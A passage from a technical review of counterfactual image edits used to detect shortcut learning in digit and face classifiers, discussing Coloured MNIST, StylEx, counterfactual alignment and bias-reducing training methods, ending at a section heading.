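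Starting from a 4, the algorithm mostly produced incomplete digits, which the classifier tended to mistake for 8s. Del Ser and colleagues suggest this happens because nearly all MNIST digits are whole. A classifier with ten outputs has to divide its score among the ten digits even when the image shows none of them, and its training doesn't determine which digit should get the score for a fragment.

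They then added an eleventh class, made up of digits with a part erased, and ran the audit again. The new edits were plausible given the enlarged dataset but no longer resembled any digit. Both runs started from one randomly chosen 4, so they do not show how common the weakness is. It is also not a shortcut, because a missing stroke does not predict "8" in the training data, so the classifier cannot have learned to use it as a sign of an 8.

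### When is a stroke a shortcut?

Delzer and Bender distinguish "true" counterfactuals, which change a feature that causes an image to belong to its class, from "false" ones, which change only other features. Their example of a false one is making a watermark more opaque. By this test, closing the top of a 4 to get a 9 is a true counterfactual, because the closed top is part of what makes a digit a 9.

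Nearly every edit of an ordinary MNIST digit passes, but this is weak evidence of the classifier's quality. The images have a plain background and no colour, so a classifier has little to rely on besides the strokes. Researchers who want to study shortcuts in digits usually have to add one to the images.

### Coloured MNIST

The best-known example comes from Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Their Coloured MNIST has two labels, "low" for the digits 0 to 4 and "high" for 5 to 9, and they built it in three steps:

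1. Give each image the label that matches its digit.
2. Switch the label with probability 0.25. A classifier that reads the digit perfectly can now be right only 75% of the time.
3. Colour "high" images red and "low" images green, but swap the colour with probability 0.2 in one training set, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test set.

Colour alone therefore predicts the label 80% or 90% of the time in training and only 10% of the time in the test.

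| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The network with ordinary training did far worse than guessing on the test set because it relied mainly on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimisation, favours features whose relation to the label is the same in every training set, which is true of the digit but not of colour. The method recovered most of the lost accuracy, though *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) later found that its practical version fails on some variants of the task, particularly when colour is the stable feature.

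What should an edit do to a classifier that has learned this shortcut? The following example is a calculation, not an experiment. Over the two training sets together, colour matches the label 85% of the time and the digit matches it 75% of the time. A red image thus has odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or 5.67 to 1, in favour of "high", and an 8 has odds of 3 to 1. For a red 8 the odds multiply to 17 to 1, which is a score of 0.94. For a red 3 they are 5.67 to 3, or 0.65. An ideal classifier trained on these data would give the scores in the middle column:

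| Image | Score for "high", using colour and digit | Score for "high", using the digit only |
|---|---|---|
| Red 8 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Green 8 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Red 3 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Green 3 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Changing the red 8 to a red 3 lowers the first classifier's score but leaves it above 0.5, while turning the 8 green flips the prediction. For the classifier that ignores colour, only changing the digit flips the prediction. A successful edit should therefore recolour the digit for the first classifier and redraw it for the second.

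Real edits would probably be less clean. The first classifier also gives some weight to the digit, so a gradient search would tend to alter the strokes as well as the colour. A distance penalty on pixels would also favour changing the strokes, because recolouring an 8 changes every inked pixel while turning it into a 3 erases only two short strokes. About two thirds of the digits from 5 to 9 in the training data are red, and a generator could learn this link and start to redraw an 8 as it turns green.

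Other versions of the dataset give each of the ten digits its own colour. In *Right for the Right Concept* (2020), a network scored 100% on the training images but 23% when the colours no longer matched the digits. It labelled a 0 as a 9 because the 0 had the colour of the training 9s. A heatmap could not show that colour was the reason, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) reports 0% accuracy with the colours inverted.

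### Measuring the effect of colour

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) changed only the colour of digits and averaged the absolute changes in the classifier's ten scores. They did not search for an edit that would flip the predicted digit. The average can be at most 0.2, which occurs when the whole score moves from one digit to another.

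Each digit in the dataset had a typical colour, and the colours of individual images varied around it. When the colours varied least, making the link between colour and digit strongest, recolouring had an effect of 0.094, nearly half the maximum. The effect fell to 0.058 when the colours varied most. Changing the digit itself had an effect of 0.152, while changing a meaningless random marker had an effect of only 0.003, so the measure picked up a relevant change and barely registered an irrelevant one.

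Researchers can recolour a digit exactly, so they can check a generator's edits against the right answer. Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder to recolour digits, and its estimates were 0.097 and 0.061. Comparing the scores of digits that already had different colours gave 0.154 and 0.118, because those digits also differ in shape.

The same researchers also trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. With enough training data, the network ignored colour, and recolouring a bar never changed its prediction. When the figures were 99% and 1%, recolouring moved the score by 0.58 on average. So a strong correlation in the training data does not always produce a shortcut. The direction of a bar predicts its label perfectly, so colour adds little useful information. In Coloured MNIST,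 the digit predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time, less often than colour does.

### Thickness and slant

Handwriting also varies in ways that do not change which digit it is. Morpho-MNIST is a version of MNIST in which researchers control the thickness, brightness and slant of the strokes. In *Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference*, Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024) trained generators that take these properties as inputs along with the digit's label. An encoder extracts the remaining handwriting style from an image, and the generator then redraws the digit in that style with, for instance, a thicker stroke.

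Thicker strokes made a classifier more likely to confuse a 4 with a 9. It confused a 6 that leaned far clockwise with 0, 2 and 8, and one that leaned far the other way with 4, 5 and 8. Changing a digit's brightness did not change its scores. Over the whole test set, slant and thickness influenced the classifier most, and brightness influenced it much less.

The dataset's creators made brightness depend on stroke thickness, so an edit that thickens a stroke also brightens it. Since changing brightness alone had so little effect, thickness is the more likely cause of the confusion between 4 and 9, but the thickness edit alone could not have shown this.

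The classifier's response to thickness would be a shortcut if thick strokes were more common among 9s in the training data and the classifier had learned to associate thickness with 9s. It may instead be responding to the changed shape, since a thick stroke fills the gap at the top of a 4 and makes it look like a 9, and people might well make the same mistake.

Taylor-Melanson and colleagues also searched for edits that flip the classifier's prediction, by gradually blending the label given to the generator from the old digit to the new one. In one version, they stopped at the first blend that flipped the prediction. They tested the edited images with two autoencoders, one trained only on the old digit and one only on the new. The new digit's autoencoder had 1.11 to 1.24 times the error of the old digit's, so the images still looked slightly more like the old digit. A gradient search that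 went further lowered the ratio to 0.65.

To guard against adversarial examples, the researchers checked whether a second classifier, trained from a different random start, gave the edited image the same label as the first. Agreement makes it less likely that the edit exploits a peculiarity of one network, but it doesn't protect against shortcuts, since two networks trained on the same coloured digits would probably both learn to use colour.

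### How people correct the same digits

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked 42 computer science students to repair digits that a network had misclassified. The network was 98.93% accurate and made 107 errors on the test set, and the researchers used 50 of them. The students saw each digit with its correct label and the network's wrong one, and edited it with an on-screen pen and eraser. The researchers told half of the students to make the smallest changes possible.

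Four automatic methods repaired the same digits. Three of them made much smaller changes than the students did, even the students who were trying to change as little as possible. The fourth was REVISE, the latent-space search that Altmeyer and colleagues used to turn a 9 into a 4. Its changes were about as large as the students' or larger, depending on the measure of distance.

The network's average confidence was also higher for the students' edits (0.94) than for the automatic ones (between 0.33 and 0.66). Delaney and colleagues conclude that people draw something close to a typical example of the right digit rather than look for the nearest point across the decision boundary. In a small pilot with five people and simple sketches, the participants added rotor blades to fix a helicopter that the network had misclassified as a mushroom, while the automatic methods altered scattered pixels.

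The evidence for typicality is weaker than the evidence for size. On a test of how well the edited digits could serve as training examples, the students' edits scored 50.05 and those of the best automatic method scored 49.25. The researchers also averaged the students' 42 drawings of each digit before making the comparison, which removes individual oddities and so may make the result look more typical than any single drawing.

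The students knew what a 5 should look like but not how the network worked, so their corrections show what people would accept as an explanation. The smallest automatic edit is better evidence of where the network's decision boundary lies. If an edit that no student would think sufficient changes the network's output, the network is responding to something that people overlook, which may be a shortcut or just an adversarial pattern.

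### Can digits stand in for photographs?

Researchers still test new methods on digits. *CounterFlow* (October 2026) uses MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects and animals, and cites their lack of personal data as one reason. Digits also require less computation. Goldwasser and Hooker needed only a simple autoencoder for MNIST, but training their face generator took three days on four graphics processors, even though they started from a model that could already generate faces.

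Digits are probably better than faces for checking whether a method works at all, because researchers can add or remove a colour and know the correct answer exactly. A method that fails to detect a classifier's reliance on colour in Coloured MNIST is unlikely to detect reliance on lipstick in face photographs.

Successful edits on digits reveal less about shortcuts than successful edits on faces. An edit that turns a 4 into a 9 normally changes the digit itself, so the new prediction is correct and doesn't reveal a shortcut. Faces have many attributes that occur together but can change separately, such as lipstick and a smile. Del Ser and colleagues saw a hint of this difference when they audited a classifier that separated shoes from other footwear with 94% accuracy. The edits changed the shoe's colour but kept its shape, which isn't possible with grey digits.

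Network size may also matter. Goyal and colleagues found that a large network relied more on the colour of digits than one with two convolutional layers. Experiments with small digit networks could therefore underestimate how readily photograph classifiers, which are usually large, learn shortcuts.

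## What do the edits show about face classifiers?

If an edit reddens the lips in one photograph, lipstick may matter to the classifier in general or only for that photograph. So after editing CelebA faces for four classifiers, Goldwasser and Hooker estimated how much each labelled attribute had changed in every edit, then averaged the changes to rank the attributes for each classifier.

### Four classifiers and a ranking of attributes

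The four networks predicted "attractive" (80% test accuracy), "smiling" (91%), CelebA's "male" label for gender (90%) and "young" (87%). The result for "young" is less impressive than it looks because about three quarters of CelebA's faces have that label, so a network that always answered "young" would be about 75% accurate. The gender network made about five times as many mistakes as the system that CelebA's makers built, and a better gender classifier might rely on different features.

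The edits came from the gradient search on StyleGAN3's codes and ended at a score of 0.75 or 0.25. To measure what had changed, Goldwasser and Hooker found codes for 10,000 CelebA faces and fitted a logistic regression to score each attribute. Each regression converts a weighted sum of the numbers in a code into a value between 0 and 1. The codes for the images before and after each edit are already known, so scoring all the attributes takes almost no extra computation.

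For a single edit, the importance of attribute j is the change in the output of its scorer, a_j:

φ_j = a_j(z′) − a_j(z)

Here z is the code of the original face and z′ the code of the edited one. Some edits raise the target classifier's score and others lower it, so in a plain average their changes would cancel out. The average over 100 edits therefore includes a sign:

Φ_j = (1/100) Σ s · φ_j

The sign s is 1 if the edit raised the classifier's score and −1 if it lowered it. Three invented edits for a "young" classifier show the effect:

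| Edit | "Young" score | Lipstick scorer | Make-up scorer | Signed change, lipstick | Signed change, make-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 → 0.75 | 0.20 → 0.60 | 0.25 → 0.55 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 → 0.25 | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.20 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.50 → 0.60 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Average | | | | +0.18 | +0.27 |

Make-up rose and fell with "young" in all three edits, but the make-up changes would add up to exactly zero without the signs that account for the direction of the "young" change. The lipstick average doesn't show that the third face lost a little lipstick as it became "younger".

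In the real experiment, heavy make-up and lipstick were among the top attributes for "young". Neither is part of being young, and an accuracy of 87% would not have led anyone to look for them.

### Make-up, lipstick or femininity?

The ranking depends on the scorers as well as the edits. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, calculated the correlations between CelebA's labels across all 202,599 images. Heavy make-up and lipstick had the strongest positive correlation of any pair, at 0.802. If half of all faces had each label, a correlation of 0.8 would mean that 90% of the faces with heavy make-up also had lipstick, compared with 10% of the rest. A "lipstick" scorer that used only eye shadow and foundation would then be right 90% of the time. If an edit darkened the eyelids and left the lips unchanged, this scorer would still give a higher lipstick score.

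Both labels are also strongly negatively correlated with "male" (−0.667 for heavy make-up and −0.789 for lipstick). An edit that made a face look more feminine without adding make-up, for instance by narrowing the jaw, could therefore raise both scores. The worry is realistic because Goldwasser and Hooker found that linear classifiers in the latent space conflated age with gender. Larger networks can have a similar problem. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the image regions behind different outputs of a CelebA network. "Blond hair" and "wavy hair" have similar label correlations with "male", but the regions for "blond hair" were closer to those for "male".

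The logistic formula also affects the ranking. If an edit raises the weighted sum by 1, a score of 0.50 rises to 0.73, but a score of 0.95 rises only to 0.98, so adding lipstick to a face already wearing plenty of it hardly changes the average. Attributes that are hard to predict from the code also tend to rank low, because their scorers give similar values for every face.

The ranking can only include attributes that have labels. CelebA has no label for hair length, so the scores could not measure changes in it, however obvious they were in the pictures. Anyone using such a ranking should also look at the edited faces.

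Goldwasser and Hooker did not plant a shortcut in any of the four networks, so there was no correct ranking to compare with theirs. The result for "young" is good evidence that raising the score tends to change at least one of a group of related features, including make-up, lipstick and a feminine appearance, but weaker evidence about which of these features the classifier uses.

### Photographing a frown

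Jeanneret and colleagues took new photographs to test a pattern they had found in ACE edits. Their age and smile classifiers worked on CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of CelebA. They noticed that many edits that turned "young" into "old" added a frown. They then photographed one person before and after frowning, in the same surroundings, and the prediction changed from "young" to "old".

Edits that added a smile also tended to give people high cheekbones and red cheeks. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore photographed someone with high cheekbones who was not smiling, and the classifier wrongly labelled the face as smiling. Red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence in that label. They describe the link between smiling and high cheekbones as a spurious correlation.

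These photographs are valuable because a camera doesn't have a generator's biases. The frown and red make-up tests also compare the same person before and after the change. The cheekbone test is weaker because a person's cheekbones can't be lowered for a second photograph. Even a good smile classifier mislabels some unsmiling faces, and this classifier may have responded to the shape of the person's mouth.

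The frown result is also ambiguous. Frowning deepens the lines between the eyebrows and narrows the eyes, so the classifier may respond to wrinkles, a sensible sign of age, rather than to the expression itself. The experiment used only one person, so it shows that a frown can flip the prediction but not how often it does. Jeanneret and colleagues picked out these two patterns by eye and do not give a failure rate for such tests.

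They also found that edits from "old" to "young" were less informative than edits from "young" to "old", so someone who had looked only at faces becoming younger might have missed the frown.

### Changing one style coordinate at a time

A single edit can add a frown, add a wrinkle and change the hair colour, making it hard to tell which of these affected the prediction. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, a method that separates such changes. It uses StyleGAN2, whose layers take a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Changing one coordinate often changes one recognisable feature, such as eyebrow thickness.

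StylEx trains the generator for a particular classifier. The generator receives the classifier's output along with the image's code, and a penalty applies if the classifier responds differently to the reconstructed image than to the original. A search called AttFind then looks for coordinates that affect the prediction. For the label "young", it works as follows:

1. Collect images that the classifier does not label "young".
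2. In each image, move one coordinate up and then down, and record how much the classifier's logit for "young" changes. Do this for every coordinate.
3. Average the changes for each coordinate and direction over the images. Ignore any coordinate that raises "young" in both directions, and select the one with the largest effect.
4. Remove the images on which this coordinate alone had a large effect. Repeat with the remaining images until none are left or the list is long enough.

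The classifiers predicted perceived gender and perceived age and were at least 95% accurate. Their faces came from FFHQ, a collection of photographs from the website Flickr, so the results do not depend on CelebA's celebrities. The supplement to *Explaining in Style* gives the researchers' names for the top eight coordinates:

| Position | Perceived gender | Perceived age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stubble beard | Skin pigmentation |
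| 2 | Moustache | Eyebrow thickness |
| 3 | Lipstick | Glasses |
| 4 | Eyebrow thickness | Dark or white hair |
| 5 | Nose width | Thickness and position of lips |
| 6 | Eye make-up | Fringe |
| 7 | Fringe | Eye make-up |
| 8 | Raised eyebrows | White or dark facial hair |

Step 4 removes the images that earlier coordinates already explain, so a coordinate's position in the list is not a simple measure of its strength. Eye make-up is seventh for age because it had the largest average effect on the images left after the first six. An average over many faces can also be a poor guide to a particular prediction. For one person, the five coordinates that most influenced the age prediction were not those with the largest average effects.

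The eye make-up result has some support from Goldwasser and Hooker, who also found make-up near the top for "young" using different photographs, a different classifier and a different generator. This agreement makes it less likely that either result comes from a quirk of one generator, but the two results could still share a cause. Make-up may go with a younger appearance in both collections of photographs, and both generators could have learned that link.

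Lang and colleagues also tested whether changing the coordinates was enough to flip predictions. On 1,000 random images, changing up to ten coordinates flipped 83.2% of gender predictions and 93.9% of age predictions. An earlier method, which picks the coordinates whose values differ most between the two labels, flipped only 14.3% and 16.9%.

Most of the gap comes from the choice of coordinates, because AttFind did almost as well with a standard StyleGAN2 that had no information about the classifier (82.7% and 93.0%). So a gender classifier often doesn't use the coordinates that differ between men's and women's faces. Training the generator for the classifier mattered much more for medical images. For retinal photographs, it raised the share of flipped predictions from 0% to 100%, since a standard generator tended to leave out the fine signs of disease.

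To test whether people could recognise the changes, the researchers showed users two animations of one coordinate changing and asked which of two others showed the same change. Users were right 96% of the time for gender and 98.3% for age, compared with 50% for guessing. For the coordinates chosen by the earlier method, they were right 78.3% of the time for gender and 85% for age.

Other users described each change in one to four words. All six who saw one age coordinate used the word "glasses". For another, all six mentioned teeth, although none of the researchers' eight names for the age coordinates does. This may be the coordinate that the researchers called "thickness and position of lips", in which case the users and the researchers named different parts of the same animation.

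The study shows that the coordinates are easy to recognise and tell apart, but not that each one changes a single attribute, because participants only had to identify the most prominent change. A coordinate that adds eye make-up and slightly smooths the skin would pass both tests.

### Long blonde hair

Del Ser and colleagues also used the genetic search from their digit audit to audit a gender classifier. The generator was AttGAN, which takes a face and a list of attribute values and redraws the face to match. The search varied these values, with the same goals as before.

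The classifier was a small network trained and tested on a total of 900 CelebA images. It correctly classified about 98% of the held-out fifth, which contained about 180 faces. The audit began with one randomly chosen portrait, of the actor Viggo Mortensen. The edits that moved the prediction furthest towards "female" gave him long blonde hair. Glasses and a smile appeared in many of the more plausible edits, and changes in brightness also affected the prediction.

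Del Ser and colleagues then counted these attributes in the classifier's training images. Glasses alone were more common among the men, but most faces with glasses, blonde hair and a smile were women's. This may explain why the edits that used glasses to make the classifier label Mortensen a woman also changed his hair and expression. A ranking like Goldwasser and Hooker's would not show this dependence on other attributes, because it gives each attribute a single average score.

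The counts support the researchers' conclusion that the classifier had picked up a bias in its data, but they are not independent confirmation, because AttGAN had learned from other CelebA images with much the same patterns. Since CelebA has no label for hair length, the search could not target long hair directly. The long hair presumably came with the blonde colour, because most blonde people in the photographs have long hair. If so, the edit was entangled, and the classifier may have responded to the colour, the length or both. A second search on another man's portrait would have shown whether the pattern was specific to Mortensen's.

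### Concept, cue or shortcut?

The features that these studies found fall roughly into three groups. Some are part of what the label means, as raised corners of the mouth are part of smiling. Others are plausible cues, which are not part of the meaning but have a dependable connection with it. The rest are suspected shortcuts, whose connection with the label probably comes from fashion, expression or the choice of photographs. The following is one reasonable way to sort them:

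| Prediction | Feature | Found by | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | White hair | Lang and colleagues | Part of the concept, if the label means looking old |
| Perceived age | Glasses | Lang and colleagues | Plausible cue |
| Age | Frown | Jeanneret and colleagues | Suspected shortcut, unless wrinkles explain it |
| "Young" | Make-up and lipstick | Goldwasser and Hooker | Suspected shortcut |
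| Smiling | High cheekbones | Jeanneret and colleagues | Plausible cue if a smile lifts the cheeks, suspected shortcut if the face is at rest |
| Smiling | Red cheeks | Jeanneret and colleagues | Suspected shortcut |
| Perceived gender | Stubble and moustache | Lang and colleagues | Plausible cue |
| Perceived gender | Lipstick and eye make-up | Lang and colleagues | Suspected shortcut |
| Gender | Long blonde hair | Del Ser and colleagues | Suspected shortcut |

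The edits cannot separate shortcuts from attributes that belong to the concept, because they depend only on the classifier, the generator and the starting photographs. Lang and Mosseri (2022) describe this limitation in *Introducing StylEx*, writing that the method "explains a classifier, not reality". Suppose two teams use the same photographs, but one labels a person "young" if their date of birth makes them under 40, and the other if they look young to an annotator. If the labels agree on every training image, the teams could train identical classifiers, and every edit would be the same, including any added lipstick. Lipstick would be a shortcut for the first team, since it does not change anyone's date of birth, but it may be part of the concept for the second, if it makes people look younger.

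CelebA's own labels are closer to the second team's. Annotators assigned them by looking at photographs, and Park and He note that the documentation has little on how the annotators settled ambiguous cases. *Exploring Correlations in Multiple Facial Attributes through Graph Attention Network* (2018) found that "young" was strongly linked with lipstick, earrings, hats and neckties, and took this as a sign that the label is subjective. It also suggests that annotators were more likely to see high cheekbones on smiling people. If so, an edit that only adds a smile can raise a "high cheekbones" score, and the increase alone would not show a shortcut. Jeanneret and colleagues had a better reason to suspect one, because the person in their photograph was not smiling.

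"Attractive" is the hardest label to sort because it records only the annotators' taste. Park and He found that the annotators called women attractive more often than men overall. But a group of attributes linked to ageing and masculinity lowered a woman's odds of the label much more than a man's, relative to a youthful, feminine group. A classifier that scores women lower for signs of age may therefore be reproducing the label accurately. That is a good reason to object to the classifier, but it does not make the dependency a shortcut.

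Sorting therefore takes people who know the subject. A later Google Research project applied StylEx to medical images, where guessing the meaning of a feature is riskier than with faces. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* proposes showing the discovered attributes to a panel of experts from several disciplines, who suggest why each one might be linked to the prediction. The project also included established clinical tasks for which doctors already knew some of the relevant features, to check whether the method found them.

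## How is dependence between face attributes measured across classifiers?

Cohen and colleagues edit a face to change one attribute classifier's score, then check whether other classifiers' scores change too. They call this counterfactual alignment. To find out whether a "smiling" classifier relies on lipstick, they edit a face until its "smiling" score falls, then run a "lipstick" classifier on the edited face. If the lipstick score falls too, the edit has changed something that both classifiers respond to. This method needs no new scorers if classifiers for the attributes already exist, whereas Goldwasser and Hooker had to fit attribute scorers before they could rank what their edits changed.

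### Relative change

The edits come from Latent Shift, the single-gradient method, and each classifier scores the face before and after the edit. The relative change for a pair of classifiers is

[f₁(x′) − f₁(x₀)] / [f_b(x′) − f_b(x₀)]

where x₀ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the original face, x′ is the edited face, f_b is the target classifier and f₁ is the classifier for another attribute.

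Suppose an edit lowers the "smiling" score from 0.9 to 0.3, and the "lipstick" score falls from 0.7 to 0.4 on the same pair of images. The relative change is −0.3 / −0.6 = 0.5, so the lipstick score fell half as far as the smiling score. A value of 1 means both scores fell equally, 0 means the lipstick score did not change, and −1 means it rose by as much as the smiling score fell. Values can fall outside this range because the lipstick score can change more than the smiling score.

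Goldwasser and Hooker use only the numerator, the change in the attribute's score. Dividing by the change in the target's score makes it easier to compare faces whose edits ended at different scores, but the ratio is unreliable when the target's score hardly changes. Suppose that on one face "smiling" falls by 0.60 and "lipstick" by 0.06, a relative change of 0.1. On another face the search stops early and both scores fall by only 0.05, a relative change of 1. The average relative change is 0.55, although across both faces lipstick fell by a total of 0.11 and smiling by 0.65. In a later experiment by Cohen and colleagues, small changes in the target's score made the ratio erratic, so they kept only faces on which that score had changed by more than 0.6.

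### Why not use correlation?

One could also record both scores at several points along the edit and calculate their correlation. Cohen and colleagues found that this gave false positives when the other score changed only slightly. For example, if "smiling" goes through 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 while "lipstick" goes through 0.700, 0.698, 0.696 and 0.694, the correlation is 1. The relative change is 0.01, which reflects much better how little the lipstick score moved.

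Jeanneret and colleagues used correlation when they introduced DiME. For each edit, they used a separate CelebA network to record whether an attribute appeared, disappeared or stayed the same. They then correlated these changes with the changes in the target attribute, compared the result with the correlation in CelebA's labels, and added up the differences over all the attributes. The total was 2.30 for DiME and 2.36 for DiVE, an earlier latent-space method. These totals were close, even though DiVE's smile edits changed 4.63 attributes on average and DiME's changed 3.72.

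This total, the Correlation Difference, uses the label correlations as its reference, so it is a poor guide to what a classifier relies on. If a smile classifier ignores lipstick, a faithful edit should not add or remove lipstick. But that edit would score worse on the Correlation Difference whenever lipstick and smiling are correlated in the labels.

### The CelebA matrix

Cohen and colleagues applied their method to classifiers for all 40 CelebA attributes, with 400 images per class. Each row of the resulting matrix shows which classifier's score the edits lowered, and each column shows the average relative change in another classifier's score. Negative values mean that the other score rose. The "male" row is largely as expected. Lowering "male" raised "wearing lipstick" (−0.69), "no beard" (−0.55) and "heavy makeup" (−0.51), and lowered "five o'clock shadow" (0.36). In the "smiling" row,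 the values are 0.63 for "high cheekbones", 0.26 for "mouth slightly open" and only 0.04 for "wearing lipstick", the suspected shortcut in many of the examples above.

The 40 classifiers share one network and differ only in the weights of its last layer. They all use the same internal features, so an edit that changes one of those features can change many scores at once.

A smaller matrix gives values for 13 of the classifiers on images that the researchers had set aside for testing. These are some of its pairs, in both directions:

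| Attribute A | Attribute B | Effect on B of lowering A | Effect on A of lowering B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Big nose | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Pointy nose | Smiling | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Smiling | High cheekbones | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Male | Wearing lipstick | −0.39 | −0.41 |
| Attractive | Heavy makeup | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Young | Wearing lipstick | −0.25 | −0.03 |

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the "male" classifier makes little use of nose size, because the alignment of "male" with "big nose" is low despite the strong correlation between the two. The alignment was 0.19 in the 400-image matrix and 0.24 here, so "little" is a fair description compared with lipstick, but some dependence may remain. For "pointy nose" and "smiling", which are hardly correlated, the effect is mainly in one direction. The "pointy nose" classifier seems to respond to something in a smile, while edits to the smile leave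 the "pointy nose" score almost unchanged.

The 0.00 for "big nose" and "male" should be read with some caution. Nine of the other twelve classifiers moved "male" by 0.01 or less, including "heavy makeup", even though make-up and "male" have a strong negative correlation in the labels. One possible reason is that the "male" classifier gives most faces a score near 0 or 1, where a change in the logit barely changes the score. If an edit lowers "smiling" by 0.6 and raises the "male" logit by 1.5, the relative change is about −0.59 for a face whose "male" logit starts at −0.5, but only −0.01 for one that starts at −6. A value near zero can therefore mean either that the edit did not affect the other classifier or that the classifier's score was too close to 0 or 1 to change much.

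The values also vary considerably between sets of images. Lowering "high cheekbones" moved "smiling" by 0.63 in the 400-image matrix but by only 0.04 on the held-out images. Cohen and colleagues also report an asymmetry between "male" and "wearing lipstick", which they attribute to the lipstick classifier relying mainly on lip colour. On the held-out images, the effects in the two directions are practically equal. I would not base a conclusion on a single cell of either matrix without looking at the face images used to compute it.

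In the "young" row, lipstick rose as "young" fell, the opposite of Goldwasser and Hooker's finding that the two go together. "Male" also fell (0.38), so edits that made people look older also made them look more feminine. The studies used different classifiers and generators, and Cohen and colleagues edited only from "young" to "old", whereas Goldwasser and Hooker edited in both directions. Any of these differences could explain the reversal. A link between lipstick and youth in one classifier may therefore not hold for another trained on the same photographs.

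### A dependency made by addition

To check that the method detects a dependency when there is one, Cohen and colleagues built a biased smile classifier:

f_biased = f_smiling + 0.3 × f_arched eyebrows

In the example shown, lowering the ordinary classifier's "smiling" score left the eyebrows as they were, and the relative change for "arched eyebrows" was 0.01. With the biased classifier, the relative change was 0.97, and the eyebrows in the edited face visibly lost their arch.

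Relative change measures how far another attribute's score moves, which can be much more than that attribute contributes to the prediction. Here, a relative change of 0.97 means that the eyebrow score fell 0.97 times as far as the biased score. But the eyebrow score has a weight of only 0.3 in the sum, so it supplied 0.3 × 0.97, or 29%, of the fall, and the smile supplied the rest.

This is an easy test. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the edit follows the eyebrow classifier's own gradient as well as the smile classifier's. For a small step of size λ, the eyebrow score changes by about

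−λ(∇f_arched · ∇f_smiling + 0.3 |∇f_arched|²)

The second term in the brackets is never negative, so it always pushes the eyebrow score down. The same eyebrow classifier then measures the result. A network that picks up an eyebrow shortcut from its training images learns its own representation of an arched eyebrow. That representation may depend on features the "arched eyebrows" classifier doesn't respond to, such as the outer end of the brow or the gap between brow and eyelid. The constructed test shows that the method can find a dependency when the scorer matches it exactly, but it doesn't test how well the method works when the match is only approximate.

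Cohen and colleagues also cancelled dependencies by adding a multiple of the "big nose" score to each of 12 classifiers. They adjusted the multiple until lowering the new score no longer moved "big nose". This greatly reduced the relative change for ten of the classifiers, and for "male" it went from 0.24 to zero. The corrected "male" classifier still responds to noses, but the added term responds in the opposite direction, and the two effects cancel on average. A zero in the matrix may also be the result of opposite effects that cancel.

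Other dependencies can also change after the correction. Lowering "pointy nose" then moved "high cheekbones" by 0.69, up from 0.28. The procedure failed altogether for "attractive", perhaps because that classifier and the "big nose" classifier rely on overlapping features.

### Blond hair before and after bias-reducing training

Cohen and colleagues also ran a harder test of whether relative change falls when a network learns to rely less on a shortcut. They used networks that predict blond hair, with the "male" classifier as the scorer and 1,024 test images, and examined two training methods. Group DRO, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), trains a network to do well on the group it handles worst. The method in *FLAC* (2023) adds a penalty that pushes the network to represent blond men and blond women similarly, and people of the same gender but different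 hair colour differently. A number α sets the penalty's strength.

| Training | Relative change of "male" | AUC for blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, compared with Group DRO | −0.052 | 0.91 |
| Group DRO | 0.025 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary, compared with FLAC | −0.081 | 0.77 |
| FLAC, α = 30,000 | −0.039 | 0.93 |
| FLAC, α = 60,000 | −0.051 | 0.92 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen blond face gets a higher "blond" score than a randomly chosen face that is not blond, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Both methods brought the relative change closer to zero and raised the AUC. With Group DRO, the relative change also switched sign, so lowering "blond" made faces look slightly less male instead of slightly more.

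All these values are very small. A value of −0.052 means that lowering the "blond" score by 0.6 raises the "male" score by 0.03. After Group DRO, the same edit lowers the "male" score by 0.015. The two ordinary networks differ by 0.029, about as much as Group DRO reduced the size of the effect. These two networks also have very different AUCs, so the improvement from 0.77 to 0.93 can't simply be credited to a weaker gender shortcut. Doubling α made the relative change slightly worse, but only by about as much as the stated uncertainty.

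Cohen and colleagues ran the same analysis on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. Lowering an ordinary network's "water bird" score moved a "water background" score by 0.35. Group DRO reduced this to 0.25 and raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.92. A third method, which trains a second time with more weight on examples misclassified the first time, did worse than ordinary training, with a shift of 0.42 and an AUC of 0.65.

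The shortcut can be harmful even though the values for blond hair are small. *FLAC* reports that an ordinary network correctly classified only about 59% of the faces that go against the training pattern, such as blond men, and that the new method raised this to about 88%. The corresponding shift in Cohen and colleagues' experiment was 0.042.

There are at least two plausible reasons for the mismatch. If most of the edited faces were blond women, their "male" scores probably started near zero and had little room to move. The choice of faces may matter more. For the CelebA matrix, Cohen and colleagues edited only faces that the target classifier had labelled "yes". If they did the same here, the sample would have excluded blond men whom the network wrongly labelled "not blond", and these are the people the shortcut harms. For a woman whom the network correctly labels blond, the easiest way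 to lower the "blond" score is to darken her hair, so her edited image is weak evidence of how the network would classify a blond man.

### False alarms and misses

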